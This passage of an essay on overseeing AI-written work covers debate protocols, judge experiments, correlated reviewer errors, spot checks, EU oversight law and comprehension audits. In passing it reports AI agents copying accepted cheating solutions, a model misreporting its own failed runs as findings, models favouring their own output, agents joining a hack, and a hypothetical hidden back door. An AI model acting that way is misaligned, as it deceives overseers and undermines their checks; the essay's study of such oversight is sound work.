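If the opponent guesses right, the debater splits that range into ten smaller ones and the opponent guesses again. After six rounds, the opponent has a one in a million chance of having found the flaw. Training would therefore reward the false argument almost every time. The equivalent in software is code with a bug that neither its author nor its reviewer can easily find.

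### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question. The estimator gives a probability for each answer, and the prover earns a small reward that grows with the probability of its own answer.
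2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few smaller ones that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A fixed rule calculates what these probabilities imply for the larger claim. If that differs from the earlier estimate, the prover gains when it named the right direction and loses when it named the wrong one.
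5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. Once a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from the person's verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the rounds count down to 0, when the person judges, the prover's average reward in round k is

ρ⁻ᵏ × direction × (new probability − earlier estimate)

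Direction is 1 for "too low," −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right." In the last round, the new probability is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The number ρ measures how strongly errors about the smaller claims can affect the larger one. If a claim is true only when two smaller claims are both true, ρ is 2, because the chance that the larger claim is false is at most twice the chance that the less likely smaller claim is false.

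Suppose the prover correctly claims that the shop's code never charges a customer twice, and that this follows from two smaller claims. There are two rounds, numbered 1 and 0. The prover's reward in step 1 is a quarter of the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer. If the estimator honestly assigns 100%, the prover's total reward is 0.25.

If the estimator dishonestly says 40%, the prover earns 0.10 at first and replies that 40% is too low. The estimator can then admit that both smaller claims are certain, which implies 100% for the larger claim, so the prover gains half of 0.6, or 0.30. Or it can stay consistent with 40%, but then it must give at least one of the smaller claims a probability of 70% or less. The prover picks that claim, the engineer finds it true, and the prover gains at least 0.30. Either way, the prover ends with at least 0.40, so the estimator would have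 lost less by telling the truth.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the huge number is prime. The estimator gives this claim a probability of 0% and the claim about each of the ten ranges 90%, since exactly one of those ten is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. If the prover can only guess which range contains the flaw, nine of its ten choices are true claims, so 90% is right on average. Saying "too low" would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding what divides the number.

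### What the guarantee depends on

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always earn a certain average reward in this game, whatever the estimator does. In the shop example, that reward is 0.25. They also proved that for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to roughly the honest prover's reward times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator doesn't need vastly more computation than the prover. In the shop example, a prover that is right 60% of the time would earn at most about 0.15. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's reward whether training had worked.

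The argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims cause only a small error in the larger one. If two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is only 4. But if a proof has a thousand steps and needs every one of them, ρ is 1,000, and a doubt of 0.1% about each step could undermine the whole proof. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but could make it useless for some work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that proof checkers could handle mathematical claims instead.

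The prover also has to know the answers to all the smaller claims, and the person has to judge the last one correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes, and its guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check wrong. Somebody has to measure both rates for each kind of work.

The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would produce one. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge could still be wrong about the engineer's particular change.

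The theorem itself illustrates why checking matters. The original version from 2025 contained an error caused by a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors of the paper.

### Experiments with human judges

Earlier experiments found that debate helped judges mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The largest recent test with people did not give debaters this advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each spoke three times, and chose again. About half of the participants began with a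 false general belief about the topic.

| What people read or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with one AI adviser, who might defend either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains after debate were statistically significant. More confident people were also right more often. Of everyone who judged the same question before and after a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. People gained nothing further from discussing the debate in a group after reading it.

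This is encouraging, but people who read a debate and judged alone were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The percentages imply that there were only about 92 of these people, too few to establish that they did better than chance. Their initial accuracy was also well below 50%, so even random second guesses would have improved it, whereas people with a single adviser started at about 50%. The debates were at most 600 words long, so the experiment didn't test whether people can follow a long or obfuscated argument.

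Debate didn't consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. So a developer can't assume that a debate that helps people will also help a weaker model that replaces them.

### Who checks the checker?

When an AI system approves work alone, no person needs to understand any particular change, but people still need a reason to trust the system. If their reason is that a second AI system checked the first, they also need a reason to trust the second. Adding more systems doesn't by itself solve this problem.

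People might be able to oversee a very capable system through a chain of weaker ones, with each system checking one slightly stronger than itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and co-authors, who studied such chains in four games. For a given difference in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Failures also add up along a chain. If each of five links works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works only 59% of the time.

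But the regress can end if people have evidence about the reviewer that doesn't come from another reviewer. The usual responses are to use independent systems, plant errors with known answers, and have people do spot checks.

### Two reviewers who miss the same flaws

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in the shop's code. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, together they still miss 10%.

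The reviewers' misses are probably partly shared and partly independent. Perhaps half of each reviewer's misses come from a false belief that every reviewer holds, such as that banks never answer late, and the other half are independent.

| Number of reviewers | Flaws missed if errors are independent | If half of each reviewer's misses are shared | If all misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
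| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle case, even a hundred reviewers would miss 5% of the flaws because they all share the same false belief. Adding reviewers makes up only for mistakes that reviewers make independently, so only a reviewer without that belief can catch the remaining flaws.

There is good reason to doubt that AI reviewers are independent. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its own work, graded by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If the model that wrote the payment code also reviewed it, it might approve code that a good engineer would reject, and prefer that code to the engineer's own version.

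This finding is about preferences, so it doesn't show how often a model overlooks its own bugs. But an example from an earlier round suggests how the two could be connected. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Another copy might well accept that explanation, because it could easily misread the results in the same way.

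Using more capable models may not solve the problem of AI systems favouring their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased and that greater capability sometimes made the bias worse.

Using different models helps. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the judges were different models with different assigned personas, but lowered it slightly, from 51% to 48%, when they were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, while in the mixed panels it was the other way round. Having seven judges instead of three made no significant difference. The researchers had instructed some of the judges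 to hold false beliefs, so these figures don't show how often real reviewers would agree on a mistake.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing one another's work. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* describes experiments by Sumer Vaid with more than 20,000 agents. 94% of coding agents copied a cheating solution after seeing that one had been accepted. A shop with several AI reviewers should therefore choose models from different developers and record each verdict before any reviewer sees the others'. Even then, the models may share mistaken beliefs about banks, because their developers may have trained them on much of the same text.

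### Errors with known answers

People can measure how independent two AI reviewers are without understanding how either one works. Suppose a software company plants 200 flaws in old code, and each reviewer misses 20. If their errors were independent, there would be about two flaws that both missed. If there are 11, their errors are strongly related, and the company should not count the second reviewer as a full extra check.

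A good result can also put a limit on the miss rate. If a reviewer finds all of 300 planted flaws, the shop can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind. This limit applies only to the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant, and the most dangerous flaws may be ones that nobody at the shop has thought of. A reviewer might also recognize planted flaws as a test and be more careful than usual.

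Checking AI work against known answers can work very well when the goal is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception. Public benchmarks measured whether a method worked, so no person had to judge the agents' reasoning. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues contrast this with research that is hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment could let an agent's errors through. Somebody still has to understand what the benchmark measures, as with any specification.

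### Spot checks by people

People can test an AI reviewer by examining a random sample of what it approved. If the reviewer approves 10,000 changes in a month and the engineer's team studies 300 of them without finding a flaw, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changes are flawed. That still allows for almost 100 flawed changes. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would have to study about 3,000 changes. These figures assume that people catch every flaw in the changes they study. If an agent had hidden a single back door in the 10,000 changes, the sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it.

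Spot checks are most useful when the problem is that there is too much to read. A team that can't read every change can spend a full day on each one it samples, running the code and tracing how it interacts with distant files. The team can also focus on changes where AI reviewers disagreed, as long as it keeps some of the sample random to catch errors that all the reviewers share.

Spot checks are much less useful when the work is too difficult for anyone on the team to understand, because the team could read 300 such changes and still not know whether the reviewer was right to approve any of them.

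## Making human understanding a condition of approval

When nobody on a team can judge a piece of work, the organization can refuse to release it until somebody can. Most rules on human oversight require a person to approve the work but don't require that person to understand it.

### Approving and understanding

The engineer at the online shop could satisfy an approval rule by clicking a button at 11:59 without opening any files. If the rule required her to understand the overnight change, she would also have to show somebody that she knows, for example, what the shop does when the bank never responds.

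Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing can satisfy any rule that requires only approval or rejection. Several coding agents, for instance, ask people to allow or deny commands whose consequences they cannot realistically judge in time. Lumbroso accepts a one-word approval if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

Lumbroso proposes that every important decision come with a statement of what would have changed it. The engineer might write, "I approved this because the code checks with the bank before it charges again. I would have rejected it otherwise." A colleague can check the code against that statement, which is impossible with "Looks good." But an agent could write the same two sentences for her, so somebody has to question her to find out whether she understands them.

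### What European law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier has to provide the system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled," as appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies,
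- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output,
- stop the system safely.

This is mainly a duty to make understanding possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires overseers to demonstrate their understanding before they approve something. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that in practice teams point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

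*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that compliance is also hard to test. An inspector can check whether the stop button halts the system, but can't as easily check whether the overseer would know when to press it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, list four things that effective oversight of agents needs. A stop button helps with two of them, control over the system and timely intervention, but not with the other two, knowledge of the system and observation of what it does.

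The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, an agent that writes code for an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

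Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators do not accept a token human review. The reviewer must know enough to judge the case on all the relevant information, and must be allowed to reverse the result.

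If the shop used an AI system to decide which customers may pay in installments, and an employee confirmed 400 refusals an hour, the employee would have nine seconds for each. That is too little time to weigh much, so the decisions would probably still count as solely automated. The rule on such decisions comes closer to requiring understanding than the AI Act does, but it protects individuals from decisions about them and wouldn't require anyone to understand the shop's payment code.

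### A minimum level of understanding

Lin and colleagues argue that a decline in understanding, which they call the Capability–Comprehension Gap, can go unnoticed until something unusual happens. They try to specify the minimum an overseer has to understand, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It depends on the field and the person's role, and it consists of three abilities, none of which can make up for the lack of another.

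| Ability | What it means | Example for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Finding unsupported steps and contradictions in the output | She questions the claim that a payment has failed if the bank hasn't answered. |
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure, without an AI summary | After a double charge, she works out which events led to it. |
| Boundary awareness | Recognizing when to stop and ask for help | She delays the release because nobody knows how the bank handles late answers. |

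An organization would test these abilities periodically, with the AI assistance switched off, because the results might otherwise reflect the assistant's abilities instead of the person's. For software, Lin and colleagues suggest that people diagnose planted bugs, explain what must always be true of the program, give their reasons before they extend the code, and trace the causes of past incidents. For medicine, their suggestions include reviewing patient charts that contain planted errors and listing possible diagnoses unaided. This wouldn't require developers to memorize syntax or doctors to give up AI in their daily work.

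If people fall below the threshold, Lin and colleagues want the organization to redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. They object to holding people accountable for systems they have no realistic chance of understanding. Their approach would also protect the engineer, because if the shop gives her one morning to understand 12,000 lines, her failure to do so is largely the shop's fault.

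The threshold is the weakest part of the proposal. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly below it, but they offer no measurements and no method for locating it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who knew a program less well found fewer of its faults, which looks more like a gradual decline. A minimum can still be useful when ability varies gradually, as in a driving test, but somebody has to choose the pass mark and justify it.

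### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a contribution to find out whether they understand it. A contribution is a piece of research or engineering, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. It can include hundreds of code changes or agent runs.

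Auditors follow the company's work continuously but can audit only a limited number of contributions. They choose some because the work is important or new, or because of warning signs, such as a team producing far more code with fewer review comments. They choose others at random. They then study the code, designs, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to learn about the work, but they have to understand it well enough to lead the discussion themselves.

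The team first hears about the audit when the auditors schedule the meeting, which follows too soon for the team to learn what it doesn't know. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defense. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the contribution, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

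For each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions about it. How much they have to know depends on the aspect.

| Depth | What the team has to show | Aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Thorough knowledge, including the reasons for important choices | Design, behavior of the software, and how the work proceeded |
| Familiarity | Good general knowledge and evidence of care | Main findings and analysis of results |
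| Limited | No more than the industry as a whole understands | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behavior |

The auditors then give one of three grades.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team can answer adequately on everything examined. | At most, optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part, or knowledge left with a departing colleague. | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check. |
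| Failure | There is a significant gap in something important, or a pattern of gaps. | Development of the contribution pauses, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even internally, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. |

After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. Individuals should not face disciplinary action or worse performance reviews, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

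### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which they generated with Claude and then edited. In the first, five people are responsible for a system that tries many ways of training a model and automatically passes the best version to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of its code. The team leader describes the design well and explains why the system combines several measures into one score. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking.

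When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the system replaces missing results with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore score higher than finished ones on tests it had not completed. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. The automated tests had passed and people had reviewed every change, so the usual records showed no problem, and the gap came to light only with the second follow-up question.

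In the other case, a model's score on one test changed by six points between two runs. The engineer doesn't know why, but names three possible causes and explains the decision to report only the second run. When pressed, the engineer admits that they can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes, because Bodkin and colleagues treat the omission as an error of scientific judgment that the engineer understands.

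That distinction will be hard to apply, and two auditors might easily give different grades. The engineer had believed that a normal second result made the first one harmless, and an auditor could reasonably call this a failure to understand the analysis.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose a fraction f of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f, so if the audits are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For this to reach a chosen probability d, the number of audits has to be at least

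n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. If 25% would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of noticing, the formula gives 16.01, so it needs 17 audits.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula doesn't include the number of contributions. If agents let a company produce ten times as many, 17 audits are still enough to detect a failure rate of 25%, but reading every change would take ten times as long.

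The calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that one result doesn't make another more likely. The second assumption is doubtful, because people on the same team work in similar ways. If a quarter of teams understood none of their work and the rest understood all of theirs, 17 audits, each of a different randomly chosen team, would have a 99% chance of revealing the problem. If the 17 audits covered only four randomly chosen teams, the chance would be 68%.

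The formula also assumes that auditors always recognize poor understanding. If they miss half the cases, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17.

A clean audit record doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If 10% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would still all pass about one time in six. Like spot checks of code, random audits can reveal a widespread problem but will probably miss the one dangerous component that nobody understands. To find that component, auditors have to rely on warning signs and their own judgment about where a gap in understanding would do the most harm.

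### Cost and delay

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours of staff time. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. This is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing. But 17 audits can show only whether the company as a whole has a problem, and getting the same assurance about each of ten divisions would take 170.

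The larger burden is the time people need to understand their work before an auditor asks about it. If audits succeed, teams will release only as much as they can explain, and the company will lose some of the speed that agents offer. Supporters would say this limit is the purpose. Whether the loss is worth it depends on how much harm the extra understanding prevents, which nobody has measured.

Auditors also face the same reading problem as everyone else. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe how METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack that OpenAI's agents had taken part in. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR used AI systems to help analyze them, at a cost of about $400,000, and was still unsure whether the answers were reliable. Comprehension auditors have an easier task because they can make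 the team show them the relevant code, but they need to know enough to ask for the right part.

### Rehearsed answers

A team could cram between the notice and the meeting, or memorize explanations that an AI system wrote. Short notice, follow-up questions, and checking the answers against records from the time make this harder. In the first fictional case, the team could have answered the opening questions from a prepared description of the design, but not the one about unfinished runs.

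Protecting individuals from punishment removes only part of the motive to cheat. A failure can delay a release that the whole team has worked on for months, so contributors may feel intense pressure from colleagues even if their own jobs are safe. Auditors may also feel pressure, especially if the company pays them or could end their access.

Some cramming would do good, though, because an engineer who studies the payment code for two days before an audit knows it better afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the possibility of an audit will make people study their work earlier, and they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. However, with 17 audits among 1,000 contributions, each contribution has less than a 2% chance of being selected, which may be too low to change many people's habits.

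### Competitors who don't take part

A company that requires human understanding before approval may fall behind one that doesn't, and could then relax its standards to catch up. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a legal requirement that binds all competing companies, with auditors the companies can't choose. A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to skip the audits. Finding enough auditors would also take time, because they need expert knowledge of AI research, which few independent organizations have.

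### What nobody understands

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI developers admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them. If an audit required people to explain why a model behaves as it does, every team would fail. The exemption for model internals is therefore unavoidable, but it leaves a large gap in what the audit covers. A team could explain exactly how it trained a model and pass with an excellent report without knowing whether the model had acquired an unwanted aim.

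An audit can at least show whether the team knows which tests for unwanted aims it ran and what those tests would miss. It can also reveal faults in the code that runs the tests or restricts the model. Bodkin and colleagues present audits as an early warning and a brake, for use alongside technical safeguards.

A strict requirement could also block work that people can safely use without understanding it. Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before he had mastered all of it, and he might well have failed an audit even though independent checkers had confirmed the proof. The requirement could likewise block software that has a complete specification and a reliable check. Bodkin and colleagues would keep human oversight until somebody makes a strong case that a system is safe without it. Their caution makes most sense for work like the shop's payment change, where no check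 covers everything people want.

### Comparison with nuclear operators

The law already makes understanding a condition of working in some professions. In the United States, the people who operate a commercial nuclear reactor's controls need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, which includes handling faults on a simulator. A license covers a specific plant and lasts six years. During that time, operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

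This system solves two of the problems with audits. Every American plant has to follow it, so none can gain an advantage by dropping it. The simulator also tests whether operators can act in an emergency, rather than only whether they can explain their work, as an audit would. An AI company could come closer to such a test by having staff diagnose a replayed incident without AI help.

But a reactor changes slowly, and physicists understand the principles behind it. An examination on how a company trains its models could be out of date within months, and some of its questions would have no agreed answers. A license also certifies a person in advance, so unlike an audit, it doesn't show what a team understood about a particular piece of work. An excellent engineer could hold a license and still approve 12,000 lines without reading them.

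The EU's rules for medicines are closer to the engineer's situation. A "Qualified Person" with specified training must certify each batch before the manufacturer can sell it. That person relies on test results and production records and doesn't watch every step, but must know enough to judge whether those records are sufficient. AI companies could combine the two approaches by licensing the people who approve high-risk changes and auditing a sample of what they approve.

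### Whether anyone does this

No AI laboratory had publicly adopted comprehension audits by early December 2026. In October, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published safety regime for advanced AI that makes development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand their work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Auditors would need such access, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

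The company would then run the pilot, in which a failed audit would not stop any work. Two auditors would grade each team separately and would have to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. If they found hardly any gaps, the company still wouldn't know whether its staff understood their work or the audits were too easy to pass. To find out, it could occasionally have capable colleagues take the audit in a team's place, without telling the auditors. These colleagues would have studied the contribution's summary but never worked on the contribution itself. If they passed as often as the real team, the audit would not be measuring understanding.
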